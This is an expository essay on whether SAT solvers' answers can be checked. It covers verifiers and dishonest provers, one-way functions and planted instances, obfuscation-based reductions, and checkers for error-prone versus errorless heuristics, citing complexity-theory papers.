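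A prover can't pass off a false "yes", because it would have to supply a satisfying assignment that doesn't exist. It can only cheat with a false "no", and each one lowers the number of "yes" answers, which the verifier can predict. With k = 10 there are 9,000 runs. If the original formula is satisfiable, the prover must give at least one false "no" in each run, so at least one of the ten questions gets 900 or more of them. The verifier tolerates a shortfall of 600. The prover can therefore succeed only if that question happens to have over 300 more satisfiable formulas than expected, which has a probability of about two in a billion for any one question.

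A standard argument then replaces the verifier's coin flips with more advice. Every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate that anyone could check using an advice string that depends only on the formula's length. This is slightly weaker than NP = coNP, but it would still collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level.

Marshall and colleagues apply a similar argument to counting. They show that if a randomised algorithm with one batch of SAT questions could solve every problem that exact counting can solve, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. So a prover probably can't do the counting for sumcheck with just one batch of questions to a SAT solver.

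A self-corrector could still choose random questions in a way that depends on the formula itself, not just its length. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to this case. They considered non-adaptive methods that solve every instance of an NP-complete problem using any program that is right on most instances of some NP problem, when an efficient program generates those instances. If such a method exists, the hierarchy again collapses to its third level. Holenstein and Künzler give a new proof of the theorem and point out that it rules out a non-adaptive self-corrector for SAT unless the hierarchy collapses.

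These results make a SAT checker seem less likely to exist, but nobody has shown that one would itself collapse the polynomial hierarchy. Feigenbaum and Fortnow note that all the known checkers for problems complete for natural complexity classes use random self-reductions. They conclude that a checker for SAT would need "radically different techniques".

### What remains possible

The largest gap in the evidence is for adaptive methods. Feigenbaum and Fortnow could extend their result only to adaptive reductions whose number of rounds grows logarithmically with the formula's length. With more rounds their argument fails, because a false "no" in an early round changes the later questions. The new questions may include more satisfiable formulas than expected, which can hide further false answers. Ordinary self-reduction for SAT, a very natural algorithm, is adaptive and takes about n rounds,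 so the result doesn't cover it.

A method could also examine the solver's code. Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem covers only methods that work with any program and use only its answers. Reading the code goes beyond Blum and Kannan's definition of a checker, but a user who has the code might not mind. Cryptography may offer another route. Holenstein and Künzler cite a proof by Mahmoody and Xiao that SAT has a checker if one-way functions can be based on NP-hardness through a randomised reduction, even if the reduction is adaptive.

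The problem becomes easy if the user has two solvers and knows that at least one of them never makes a mistake. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* calls a procedure for this situation a *selector* and shows that every problem with a suitable self-reduction has one. For SAT, if the solvers agree, their answer is right. If they disagree, the user runs the self-reduction with the solver that answered "yes". If this produces a satisfying assignment, the formula is satisfiable. If it doesn't, that solver has made a mistake, so the other solver's "no" must be right. This confirms a "no" with about n questions and no randomness. But the assumption is strong, since two solvers that are each right on 99.9 per cent of formulas may both be wrong on some.

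Recent research has made more progress on reducing the computation that interactive proofs require than on whether a checker exists. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol whose prover takes at most polynomially longer than the Davis-Putnam procedure, a 1960 solving method that uses *resolution*. Resolution combines a clause containing x with a clause containing (not x) and drops x from the result. In the sumcheck example, x1 and (not x1 or x2) give x2, and x2 and (not x2) give the empty clause, which can't be true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when resolution can reach the empty clause. The protocol represents each intermediate formula as a polynomial, so the verifier can test the steps at random points without reading all the clauses. In experiments, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than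 one that checks the whole resolution proof. But modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than Davis-Putnam, so the protocol isn't yet useful in practice.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to arbitrary resolution proofs by using two provers that can't communicate. The verifier's time is proportional to the length of the formula plus the logarithm of the length of the proof. The provers' time is proportional to the length of the proof times the number of variables. In tests of a prototype on formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses, the verifier was again several orders of magnitude faster than a conventional proof checker, but the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver PicoSAT.

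Neither protocol gives a checker for SAT, because the prover needs a complete resolution proof, not just a solver's answers to other formulas. For some unsatisfiable formulas, even the shortest resolution proof is exponentially long. The two-prover protocol also requires that the provers don't communicate, which the verifier can't test. Czerner and colleagues therefore recommend such protocols to protect against accidental errors, not deliberate attacks.

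## What does a one-way function add to a checker?

A one-way function f lets a user create hard formulas with known solutions. The user picks a random input x, computes y = f(x), and uses Cook's translation to produce a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some input of f gives y. The user already knows the solution x, but the solver receives only the formula and must invert f to solve it.

For example, the user can multiply the primes 101 and 113 and ask the solver whether 11,413 is the product of two numbers greater than 1. (A serious test would use primes with hundreds of digits.) If the solver outputs "no", the user can prove it wrong. A formula made together with its solution is a *planted instance*. It exposes a false "no" only on a formula that the user made, but the user wants to check a "no" on a formula whose answer they don't know.

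### Making planted formulas that are hard

Planting a solution doesn't guarantee that the formula is hard. *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems* (Abadi, Allender and colleagues, 1990) describes a natural method that fails. The method starts with a random assignment t and picks three random variables for each clause. Of the eight ways to negate some, all or none of them, seven give a clause that t satisfies, and the method picks one of those seven at random.

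In four of the seven sign patterns that t satisfies, a given variable appears with the sign that t makes true, and in the other three it appears with the opposite sign. Counting signs therefore reveals t if the formula has enough clauses. With 100 variables and 20,000 clauses, each variable appears about 600 times, about 343 times with the sign that t makes true and 257 with the opposite sign.

An obvious repair is to require that t also make at least one part of each clause false. This leaves six ways and makes both signs equally common. But any two parts of a clause have opposite truth values under t in four of the six ways, so with more clauses, statistics about pairs of variables reveal t instead.

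Abadi and colleagues define an *invulnerable generator* as an efficient program that outputs instances with solutions, such that every efficient adversary given only the instance has at least some fixed probability of failing to solve it. A one-way function gives such a generator by the procedure above. Conversely, a generator gives a one-way function f, which maps the generator's coin flips to the instance it outputs, leaving out the solution. Anyone who could invert f could recover suitable coin flips, run the generator on them, and read off a solution.

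The paper proves that if any NP problem has an invulnerable generator, SAT has one too. So even if factoring is easy, SAT still has hard planted instances as long as some other NP problem does. The paper also shows how to make a generator harder to attack by running a good attack on each new instance and discarding the instances it solves. If adversaries fail on half of a generator's instances, repeating this step raises their failure rate to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Abadi and colleagues point out that the definition guarantees hard instances at infinitely many lengths, but that those lengths may be too large to use or difficult to find.

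We might be able to create hard NP problems easily, but not hard planted ones, whose solutions we know. This possibility is Pessiland, one of five possible worlds that Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995 and Communications of the ACM summarises. *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2026) still describes it as an open question whether being able to create hard problems easily implies that one-way functions exist. A one-way function adds the known solution, which a tester needs to be sure that a "no" is wrong.

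One-way functions also provide unsatisfiable test formulas. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed how to turn any one-way function into a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random one. A generator that stretches n bits to 2n bits has at most 2^n outputs, so a truly random string of 2n bits is one of them with probability at most 2^-n. A formula that is satisfiable exactly when some seed produces this random string is therefore almost certainly unsatisfiable, and the user knows this without having a proof. If half the test formulas are built from the generator's outputs and half from random strings, an efficient solver can do only negligibly better than guessing at which ones are satisfiable.

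### What 500 correct answers prove

A solver that fails on 1 per cent of planted formulas passes all 500 of 500 independent tests with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. About 1,400 tests bring this probability below one in a million. In general, if the solver fails on a share δ of planted formulas, about ln(1/ε)/δ tests bring its chance of passing below ε.

The solver has to produce an input that f maps to y. All these formulas are satisfiable, so if "yes" were enough, a program that always outputs "yes" would pass. If the solver gives only yes-or-no answers, the user extracts the input by self-reduction. Any input that f maps to y is a solution, even if it isn't the x that the user picked. Failure to find one proves that the solver made a mistake somewhere.

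These tests form a self-tester only for inverting f. They don't yet show whether the program is right about the user's own formula, which may describe a timetable or a circuit and may have no solution. For example, a program could solve every formula that describes f and output "no" for everything else. It would pass every test but be wrong on every other satisfiable formula.

The graph isomorphism checker avoids this problem because its random relabelling hides where the test graph came from. Nobody knows a comparable way to disguise an arbitrary formula as a planted one using only a one-way function.

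### Accepting only solvers that can invert f

A user could still decide to trust a "no" only from a solver that can invert f. The following checker is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result:

1. The user submits a formula. If the answer is "yes", the user looks for a satisfying assignment by self-reduction, as before.
2. If the answer is "no", the user picks a random x and uses the solver to look for an input that f maps to f(x).
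3. The user accepts the "no" if the solver finds such an input, and rejects it otherwise.

A solver that is right on every formula always passes. If f is one-way and the solver is efficient, then the solver and the self-reduction together form an efficient algorithm that tries to invert f, so for large enough inputs they succeed only with negligible probability. The user therefore almost never accepts a wrong "no" from an efficient solver.

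But the user almost never accepts a correct "no" from an efficient solver either, so for these solvers the checker is no more useful than one that rejects every "no". Even a heuristic that is right on every formula the user cares about fails the check, because it can't invert f.

This checker doesn't meet Blum and Kannan's definition of a program checker, which requires soundness against every program, however slow. The checker would accept every false "no" from a program that solves only formulas about f. Such a program can't be efficient if f is one-way, but the definition still covers it.

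Making the test easier doesn't help. If x has only 20 bits, a solver can pass by trying all of the roughly one million possible inputs, so passing shows only that f is easy to invert at this size. At the other extreme, f could encrypt a fixed message with AES-128, using x as the 128-bit key. *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity* (Ilango and Lombardi, 2025) puts the best known attack on AES-128 at about 2^126.1 steps. No solver in use is likely to pass this test, because passing would mean breaking a standard cipher.

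As of October 2026, no published checker seems to use one-way functions alone to confirm the answers of efficient heuristics. Any test that requires the solver to invert a one-way function excludes every efficient heuristic, which limits what a checker could guarantee about imperfect solvers.

### If inverting f were enough to solve SAT

The inversion test would give information about the user's formula if the ability to invert f could be used to solve SAT. Mahmoody and Xiao (2009) prove in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT* that SAT would then have a program checker, a result they obtained jointly with Thomas Holenstein.

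The theorem assumes a *reduction* from SAT to inverting f, meaning an efficient randomised algorithm that decides whether any given formula is satisfiable by asking an oracle to invert f on strings. The reduction may be adaptive, so each query can depend on earlier answers. It must work with every oracle that inverts f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ over random x, where 1/δ grows at most polynomially, regardless of how the oracle works, how long it takes, or where it fails.

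Given such a reduction, the checker for a formula of length n works as follows:

1. *Turn the solver into an inverter.* To invert f on a string y, the checker writes the formula for "some input of f gives y" and uses the solver to find a solution by self-reduction.
2. *Measure the inverter on planted outputs.* For every input length that the reduction might use, the checker picks many random inputs x, computes f(x), and counts how often the inverter succeeds. If it fails too often at any length, the checker outputs BUGGY.
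3. *Run the reduction.* The checker runs the reduction on the user's formula and answers its questions with the inverter. It then compares the result with the solver's original answer.

If the solver is perfect, the inverter never fails and the reduction gives the right result, so the checker accepts. If a faulty solver's inverter fails on more than a share δ of outputs at some length, step 2 almost certainly detects the failure. Otherwise, the inverter is good enough for the reduction, so the reduction's result is almost certainly right and contradicts the solver's wrong answer.

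This checker catches the specialist program that passed the simple inversion test. The program inverts f perfectly but outputs "no" for the user's satisfiable formula. The reduction uses the program's inversions of f to get the correct answer, "satisfiable", which shows that "no" was wrong.

Mahmoody and Xiao use n/δ² tests per length and allow up to a fraction δ/6 of them to fail. For n = 100 and δ = 1 per cent, this means a million tests. A perfect solver never fails these tests, so the checker could instead reject at the first failure. About 1,400 tests would then give an error probability below one in a million.

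The theorem allows adaptive reductions, which Feigenbaum and Fortnow's argument mostly couldn't handle. This works because a checker is querying a fixed function rather than a dishonest prover, so once the inverter has passed the tests, its answers can't change in response to the reduction's queries.

Planted outputs matter because all of them have solutions. Mahmoody and Xiao also consider other NP problems with random instances, only some of which have solutions. To detect false "no" answers there, the checker needs the share of solvable instances as advice, as in Feigenbaum and Fortnow's proof. The advice takes about log(2/δ) bits for each length, or 8 bits for δ = 1 per cent. For a one-way function the share is always 1, so the checker needs no advice.

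### Why the existence of one-way functions isn't enough

The theorem requires the reduction, which is a different assumption from the existence of one-way functions. Factoring could be hard enough for cryptography even if being able to factor numbers didn't help solve SAT. Multiplying primes would then be one-way, but the theorem wouldn't apply to SAT. Conversely, if P = NP, there are no one-way functions, but a trivial reduction exists because it can solve the formula without querying the oracle.

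Even with the reduction, the checker wouldn't confirm efficient solvers' answers on large formulas if SAT is as hard as most researchers believe. By the proof, if an efficient solver gave an inverter good enough to pass the tests for formulas of some length, the solver and the reduction together would be an efficient randomised algorithm that decides every formula of that length. If no such algorithm works for large formulas, every efficient solver fails the tests on them. The checker would still settle the open question about SAT, and it could confirm answers from slow solvers, but it would output BUGGY for a fast heuristic on large formulas even when the heuristic's answer is right.

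The theorem can also serve as evidence against the reduction. Mahmoody and Xiao note that there is no widely held belief about whether SAT has a checker. But the question had been open for 20 years when they wrote, and finding the reduction would answer it, so they conclude that such a reduction will be hard to find by standard techniques.

They draw the same conclusion about some other problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Every finite game has one, so "no solution" is always a wrong answer, and the user can test any solution the solver outputs. SAT would therefore have a checker if it had a randomised reduction to finding Nash equilibria. It would also have one if an algorithm for PAC learning, a standard problem in machine learning, could be used to solve SAT.

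### Barriers to finding the reduction

Cryptographers wanted a reduction from SAT to inverting a one-way function long before anyone connected it to checkers. It would let them base one-way functions on the assumption that NP-complete problems are hard for some inputs, which is weaker than the assumptions they use now. Holenstein and Künzler survey the evidence that simple versions of this plan can't work.

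There is strong evidence against non-adaptive reductions. Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem already implies that such a reduction would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. Akavia, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Moshkovitz (2006) used the additional structure of one-way functions to strengthen this result. They concluded, as Holenstein and Künzler report, that every unsatisfiable formula would have an interactive proof with a constant number of messages, which would collapse the hierarchy to its second level.

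Adaptive reductions are harder to exclude, except for special functions. Gilles Brassard showed in 1979 that one-way permutations, where each output has exactly one input, probably can't come from any reduction of this kind. Suppose a verifier sends the reduction's coin flips to a prover, who returns an answer to each question. The verifier can test every answer by applying f, and each question has only one right answer, so a dishonest prover can't substitute another and the reduction's result is reliable. If many inputs give the same output, the prover can choose among them after learning the coin flips. The reduction's guarantee doesn't cover this, because it assumes an oracle whose answers don't depend on the coins.

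Later research extended the barriers to stronger cryptographic tools. Haitner, Mahmoody and Xiao studied collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output. They showed that a constant-round reduction basing such functions on NP-hardness would collapse the hierarchy to its second level, and that a reduction with any number of rounds would give SAT a checker. Bogdanov and Lee proved that even an adaptive reduction to breaking certain homomorphic encryption schemes, which allow computation on encrypted data, would collapse the hierarchy to the same level. Neither result covers one-way functions in general.

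Lattice problems come closest to a positive result. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n-dimensional space, and a standard problem is to estimate the length of its shortest non-zero vector to within some factor. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving certain random lattice problems is enough to approximate this length for every lattice, and cryptographers have built one-way functions from such results. Several of the reductions behind these results are adaptive.

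However, the approximate problems they start from are probably not NP-hard. According to Mahmoody and Xiao, the known constructions of one-way functions need an approximation factor above √(n/log n), while researchers have proved NP-hardness only for much smaller factors, such as any constant. Mahmoody and Xiao also prove that NP-hardness at factors of √(n/log n) or more, even under adaptive randomised reductions, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level.

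These barriers wouldn't apply to a reduction that examines the solver's code. Holenstein and Künzler describe how Gutfreund and colleagues construct, for any efficient algorithm that tries to decide SAT, a distribution of formulas that is hard for that algorithm. This could help a tester find a solver's mistakes. But the distribution depends on the algorithm, so it doesn't provide one function f that is hard for every efficient algorithm to invert.

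### Reductions that use obfuscation

Recent reductions from SAT to inverting a function rely on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their scrambled versions apart. The security of existing candidate constructions rests on unproven assumptions.

Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, in *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, showed in 2014 that one-way functions exist if such an obfuscator exists and no efficient randomised algorithm solves SAT, even at only infinitely many lengths. In the simplest version of their argument, the obfuscator never changes what a program computes. Let Z be a program that always outputs 0, and let f(r) be the result of scrambling Z with random bits r. Given a formula, scramble it in the same way and ask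 an inverter for random bits that produce this result from Z:

- If the formula is unsatisfiable, it computes the same function as Z. An efficient inverter can't tell the two scrambled versions apart, so it succeeds about as often as it does on outputs of f.
- If the formula is satisfiable, its scrambled version outputs 1 on some input. No scrambled version of Z does that, so the inverter always fails.

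An efficient inverter would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. But Mahmoody and Xiao's theorem requires a reduction that works with every inverter, including slow ones. A slow inverter might succeed on every scrambled version of Z and fail on every scrambled version of an unsatisfiable formula, since the two sets of scrambled programs may not overlap. A perfect SAT solver could do the same. The reduction would then output "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable formula, and the checker would reject a perfect solver.

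Ilango and Lombardi give a newer reduction that finds solutions directly. It starts with Valiant and Vazirani's standard method, which adds random conditions to a satisfiable formula so that, with reasonable probability, exactly one solution w remains. The reduction then picks a random string z and flips the variables wherever z has a 1, which moves w to a random place. The resulting formula computes the same function as a program that outputs 1 on a single random input and 0 on all others. After scrambling, an efficient solver can't tell whether it has received the formula or the program.

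This is the disguise that a one-way function alone didn't provide. To create a planted instance, the user can choose a random input x, write a program that outputs 1 only on x, scramble it, and translate it into a formula. A solver that finds the hidden input in most planted instances must also solve most disguised formulas that have one solution, and the user then recovers w by reversing the flips. Ilango and Lombardi show that if an algorithm solves a share ε of the planted instances in time T, then SAT can be solved on every input in time roughly T/ε.

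Their reduction, at least as proved, doesn't meet Mahmoody and Xiao's hypothesis either, because the proof covers only solvers that can't break the obfuscation within their time limit. A solver with unlimited time could recognise the planted instances, solve those, and output "no" for the disguised formulas.

The reduction does seem to give a weaker kind of checker, though this is again a derivation, not a result from the paper. After the solver answers "no", the user tests it on planted instances and then submits many disguised copies of the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a perfect solver passes the tests and finds no solution to any copy. If the formula is satisfiable, some copies have exactly one solution, and a solver that passed the tests will solve most of those copies unless it has enough time to break the obfuscation.

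Unlike the simple inversion test, this checker could confirm the answers of a correct but slow solver. A brute-force solver tries every assignment, which takes about 2^n steps for a formula with n variables. Under the strong security assumption that Ilango and Lombardi use, the user can scramble the programs so that telling them apart takes much longer than 2^n steps, and still do only polynomial work. The brute-force solver would then pass the tests, and the user could check its "no" without repeating the search. A polynomial-time heuristic would still fail on large planted instances if SAT is hard, so the user would reject its answers even when they are right.

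## What can a checker promise about a solver that is known to err?

If P ≠ NP, every efficient SAT solver is wrong about infinitely many formulas. If a solver were wrong about only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers would make it an efficient solver that is never wrong. A checker for efficient solvers therefore has to work with solvers that make mistakes. Someone with such a solver's code can even use the solver to find some of its mistakes.

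### Using a solver to find its own mistakes

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, start from the statement "this solver is wrong about some formula of length n". If an efficient program could test certificates for this statement, Cook's translation would turn the statement into a formula that the user could submit to the same solver. If the statement is true, a "no" from the solver is a mistake, and after a "yes" the user can search for a certificate, which contains a formula that the solver gets wrong.

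The difficulty is that some mistakes have no known certificate. If the solver outputs "yes" for an unsatisfiable formula, proving the mistake means proving that the formula is unsatisfiable. Gutfreund and colleagues avoid this by building a search version of the solver, which does the following with a formula x:

1. It submits x to the solver, and outputs "no" if the solver does.
2. If the solver outputs "yes", it looks for a solution by self-reduction, except that at each step it submits both versions of the formula, with the next variable set to true and to false.
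3. If both versions get a "no", although the formula they came from got a "yes", it stops and outputs all three formulas. At least one of the three answers must be wrong.
4. If it reaches a satisfying assignment, it outputs "yes" and the assignment.

The search version never outputs a false "yes", so it can fail only by missing a solution that exists. The statement "the search version fails on some satisfiable formula of length n" does have short certificates. Each consists of a formula and a satisfying assignment, and a program can test it by substituting the assignment and running the search version on the formula. Let φ be the translation of this statement into SAT. If the statement is true, running the search version on φ has three possible results:

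- It outputs three formulas, and the solver is wrong about at least one of them.
- It outputs "no". The solver must have answered "no" to φ, which is satisfiable, so φ is itself a mistake.
- It outputs a solution to φ. The solution contains a satisfiable formula x on which the search version fails. The user runs the search version on x and gets either a "no", which is wrong, or three formulas that include a mistake.

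At every length where the search version misses a solution, the user ends up with at most three formulas, and the solver is wrong about at least one of them. If P ≠ NP, there are infinitely many such lengths, but the user can't tell whether a given n is one of them. If the search version misses nothing at length n, φ is unsatisfiable, and a correct "no" for φ looks just like the mistake in the second case.

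The method also needs the solver's code, because φ describes a run of the search version step by step. If a run takes a million steps, φ has at least about a million variables, and the mistake may be on φ rather than on a formula of the size the user cares about.

No efficient heuristic does well on every kind of input unless NP is easy. Gutfreund and colleagues show that if P ≠ NP, then for every efficient deterministic solver, some efficient program generates formulas on which the solver errs with probability above 1/6, at infinitely many lengths. Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raises this to just under 1/3 and covers randomised solvers, assuming that NP has no efficient randomised algorithms. The generating program is different for each solver, so a solver may still do very well on one user's formulas.

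### Finding a missed formula and its solution

Three formulas, at least one of which the solver gets wrong, are not proof of an error that a user could show to someone else. Gutfreund and colleagues left open whether a procedure could output a satisfiable formula that the solver gets wrong, together with a satisfying assignment. Adam Smith, who suggested the problem, called such a procedure a "dreambreaker", since it would refute any claim to have an efficient solver for SAT.

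*Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions* (Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan, 2009) gives a procedure for finding satisfiable formulas that an efficient search program fails to solve. The procedure takes the program's code, a bound on its running time, and a length n. The paper assumes that the program tests every assignment before printing it, so it can err only by outputting "no" for a satisfiable formula. If P ≠ NP, then for infinitely many n the procedure outputs a formula of length n for which the program outputs "no", along with an assignment that satisfies the formula. The result for randomised programs assumes instead that NP has no efficient randomised algorithms.

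The construction uses a formula Φ_n, which is satisfiable exactly when the program misses some satisfiable formula whose length lies between n^(1/k) and n, for a suitable constant k. A solution to Φ_n contains both the missed formula and an assignment that satisfies it. There are two cases:

- The program finds solutions to Φ_n for infinitely many n. Each of these solutions is already the desired output.
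- Beyond some length, the program never finds a solution to any Φ_n. As soon as one such formula is satisfiable, it is a formula that the program misses, and this makes longer formulas of the same kind satisfiable too.

In the second case, the procedure can find the assignment without the program. A solution to Φ_n can consist of a shorter formula Φ_j and a solution to Φ_j, which in turn can consist of a still shorter formula and its solution. The procedure continues down to a formula of fixed size, solves it by trying every assignment, and combines the solutions. The range of lengths in the definition of Φ_n ensures that a suitable shorter formula always exists.

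The proof doesn't determine which lengths work or how far apart they are. Pich and Santhanam (2023), in *Towards P ≠ NP from Extended Frege lower bounds*, want a missed formula and its solution at every length where a program misses a solution. Nobody knows how to do this without further assumptions, but it is possible if one-way functions exist and some problem solvable in exponential time is hard even for very large circuits. The missed formulas are then statements of the form "some input of h gives b" for a one-way function h, like the planted instances that a user can make at random.

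Bogdanov and colleagues also show how to make planted formulas without assuming one-way functions, if the user may spend more time than the solver. They assume instead that NP has no efficient randomised algorithms. For any polynomial time limit, a single efficient program then generates formulas with solutions that, at infinitely many lengths, every search program within the limit misses with probability above 2/3. This program has to run for longer than the limit, whereas planted formulas from a one-way function are hard even for solvers that run for much longer than it took to make them.

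### Why the standard guarantee is too weak

A formula that the solver gets wrong proves that the solver is faulty, but it is no evidence about whether the solver answers the user's formula correctly. A solver that fails on some enormous formula about its own code may still be right about every timetable and circuit its users submit.

Blum and Kannan's definition has the same weakness. It only requires a checker to accept answers from a solver that is right on all instances. If P ≠ NP, every efficient SAT solver is wrong on some instances, so a checker could correctly output BUGGY for all of these solvers on every formula and still meet the definition.

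For every formula, a checker for an imperfect solver should still have only a tiny probability of confirming a wrong answer. But instead of accepting every answer from a perfect solver, it should confirm a large share of the answers from a good one and abstain on the rest. This share, called the checker's *coverage*, depends on which formulas the user submits.

### A ceiling on coverage

An efficient solver paired with an efficient sound checker is itself an efficient algorithm. For each formula, the pair outputs "yes", "no" or "I do not know", and it is almost never wrong when it outputs "yes" or "no". If it never abstained, it would decide every formula with a tiny probability of error, so SAT and every other problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm. If SAT has no such algorithm, every such pair must abstain on some formulas, at infinitely many lengths.

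Vereshchagin's result lowers the maximum coverage for some inputs. The solver and checker together become an ordinary solver if they print "no" whenever they would abstain. By his theorem, some efficient program generates formulas on which this solver errs with probability just under 1/3. Since confirmed answers are almost never wrong, nearly all these errors come from abstentions, so the pair's coverage on these formulas is at most about 2/3. This bound is derived from his theorem and is not a published result about checkers. On other formulas, coverage could still be close to 100 per cent.

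An invented example shows what a user gains. A solver processes 1,000 formulas, of which 400 are satisfiable:

| Solver's answer | Checker's verdict | Formulas | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes", with a solution that passes the test | confirmed | 380 | 0 |
| "no" | confirmed | 450 | 0 |
| "no" | abstains | 170 | 20 |

The solver alone is right on 98 per cent of the formulas, but any of its 620 "no" answers could be one of the 20 mistakes. With the checker, the user can rely on 830 answers, a coverage of 83 per cent, and none of them is wrong. All 20 mistakes are among the remaining 170 answers, so nearly 12 per cent of those are wrong. The user can spend more computing time on those formulas or treat their answers with caution.

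The coverage of 83 per cent partly reflects answers that are easy to check, since testing the solutions alone would confirm 38 per cent of the answers. The checker's real contribution is to confirm 450 of the 600 correct "no" answers, or 75 per cent.

If the checker accepts a wrong "no" with probability at most one in a million, that bound holds for every formula. The 83 per cent coverage applies only to this batch, and coverage could be much lower for a batch with more difficult unsatisfiable formulas.

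### Errorless and error-prone heuristics

Complexity theorists have studied, under other names, the difference between the solver alone and the solver with its checker. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) defines both for a problem L and a distribution D_n of instances for each n. The algorithm A receives an instance x, the number n and a failure rate δ that the user chooses, and its running time may grow polynomially in n and 1/δ. L(x) is the right answer for x.

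- A is an *error-prone heuristic* if, for x drawn from D_n, the probability that A's output differs from L(x) is at most δ.
- A is an *errorless heuristic* if it also meets a second condition. For every x that D_n can produce, the probability that A outputs a wrong answer, as opposed to the right one or "I do not know", is at most δ.

The first condition averages over instances as well as coin flips, so A may be certain to fail on a few instances. "I do not know" is a failure under this condition, so an errorless heuristic has a coverage of at least 1 − δ. The second condition holds for each instance separately, and only A's coin flips can cause an error. If A flips no coins and δ is below 1, it is never wrong when it answers. For a fixed failure rate, the solver in the example is error-prone with 2 per cent failures, and the solver and checker together are errorless with 17 per cent failures.

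Any errorless heuristic becomes an error-prone one if it prints a guess instead of "I do not know". Turning an error-prone heuristic into an errorless one can be much harder, as random formulas show. Lecture notes for the University of Ottawa's *CSI 5138* (2023), a course on computational complexity, consider formulas with n variables and m clauses, where each clause contains three random variables with random signs. A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of solutions is 2^n × (7/8)^m. With 1,000 variables and 6,000 clauses, this is about 10^-47. An error-prone heuristic that always prints "no" is therefore almost always right on these formulas.

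An errorless heuristic has to find evidence in each formula that no assignment satisfies it. This is easy when there are enough clauses. If a formula has n variables and the number of clauses approaches n^3, some three variables are likely to appear together with all eight patterns of signs, and no assignment can satisfy all eight clauses. The best efficient method reported in the notes needs about n^1.5 clauses, which is about 32,000 for 1,000 variables. Random formulas with 1,000 variables and between 6,000 and nearly 32,000 clauses are almost always unsatisfiable, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm this for most of them.

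The notes give another example from graphs in which each pair of vertices has an edge with probability 1/2. A *clique* is a set of vertices with edges between all of them. In a graph with a million vertices, a clique of more than about 40 vertices is very unlikely, so "no" is again a good guess when the question is whether the graph has one. To confirm a "no" for a particular graph, a program can write the graph as a matrix with 1 for each edge, −1 for each missing edge and 1 on the diagonal. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, the matrix stretches some vector by a factor of at least k. A random matrix of this kind almost never stretches any vector by more than 10√n, where n is the number of vertices, so the limit here is 10,000. The program can compute the largest stretch efficiently and so can usually rule out cliques of more than 10,000 vertices. For sizes from about 41 to 10,000,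 the notes report no efficient errorless heuristic.

These examples concern particular distributions and don't show that errorless heuristics are impossible. Russell Impagliazzo asked the general question in 1995. If every NP problem has an efficient error-prone heuristic for every distribution that an efficient program can sample, does every NP problem also have an efficient errorless one? The question is still open.

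### When a conversion exists, so does a checker

Hirahara and Santhanam show that a slightly stronger version of Impagliazzo's question is equivalent to a question about checkers. They define an *average-case checker* for a problem L and a distribution D. It has oracle access to a solver and outputs "yes", "no" or "I do not know", under two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the solver is right on all instances, then for x drawn from D the checker outputs the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ.
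- *Soundness*: for every solver and every x that D can produce, the checker outputs a wrong answer with probability at most δ.

Soundness is as strict as in Blum and Kannan's definition, but completeness is weaker because the checker may abstain on a fraction δ of instances even when the solver is perfect.

They also define a conversion from error-prone to errorless heuristics as an efficient procedure with oracle access to a solver for some problem L′. If the solver's failure rate on a distribution D′ is as low as the procedure specifies, the procedure and the solver together form an errorless heuristic for L and D. The conversion must work with every such solver, efficient or not.

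Their theorem says that for every NP-complete problem L, the following two statements are equivalent:

1. For every distribution D that an efficient program can sample, L and D have an average-case checker.
2. For every such D, there is a conversion to L and D from some problem L′ in NP and some distribution D′ that an efficient program can sample.

The checker and the conversion must be non-adaptive. Both are randomised and may use advice, which can depend on δ and the input's length. The programs that sample the distributions may also use advice. The theorem does not show whether the two statements are true or false.

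**From a checker to a conversion.** Soundness already holds for every solver, so only completeness remains to be proved. The checker is guaranteed to answer when the solver is perfect, but the conversion has to succeed with one that is only very good. Since the checker receives only the answers to its own queries, it behaves exactly as it would with a perfect solver if all of those answers are right.

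Let D′ be the distribution of a randomly chosen question that the checker asks about a random instance from D. If the checker asks at most p questions, a solver that fails on a share δ/(2p) of D′ gives at least one wrong answer with probability at most δ/2. This leaves the other δ/2 for the checker's own abstentions. With 1,000 questions and δ = 2 per cent, this allows the solver to be wrong on at most one in 100,000 instances from D′. Coverage therefore depends on the solver's accuracy on the checker's questions, which may look very different from the user's formulas.

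This step relies on the checker being non-adaptive, which lets an efficient program sample D′ by generating the checker's questions. If later questions depended on earlier answers, the program would first have to solve instances of L.

**From a conversion to a checker.** Here soundness is the difficulty, because the conversion promises nothing if the solver is often wrong on D′. The checker therefore tests the solver first:

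1. It uses the solver for L to find solutions to instances of L′. This is possible because L is NP-complete. Ordinary self-reduction would be adaptive, so the checker uses a randomised method that asks all its questions at once.
2. It runs Mahmoody and Xiao's test on instances from D′, with the share of solvable instances as advice. If the solver fails, the checker outputs "I do not know".
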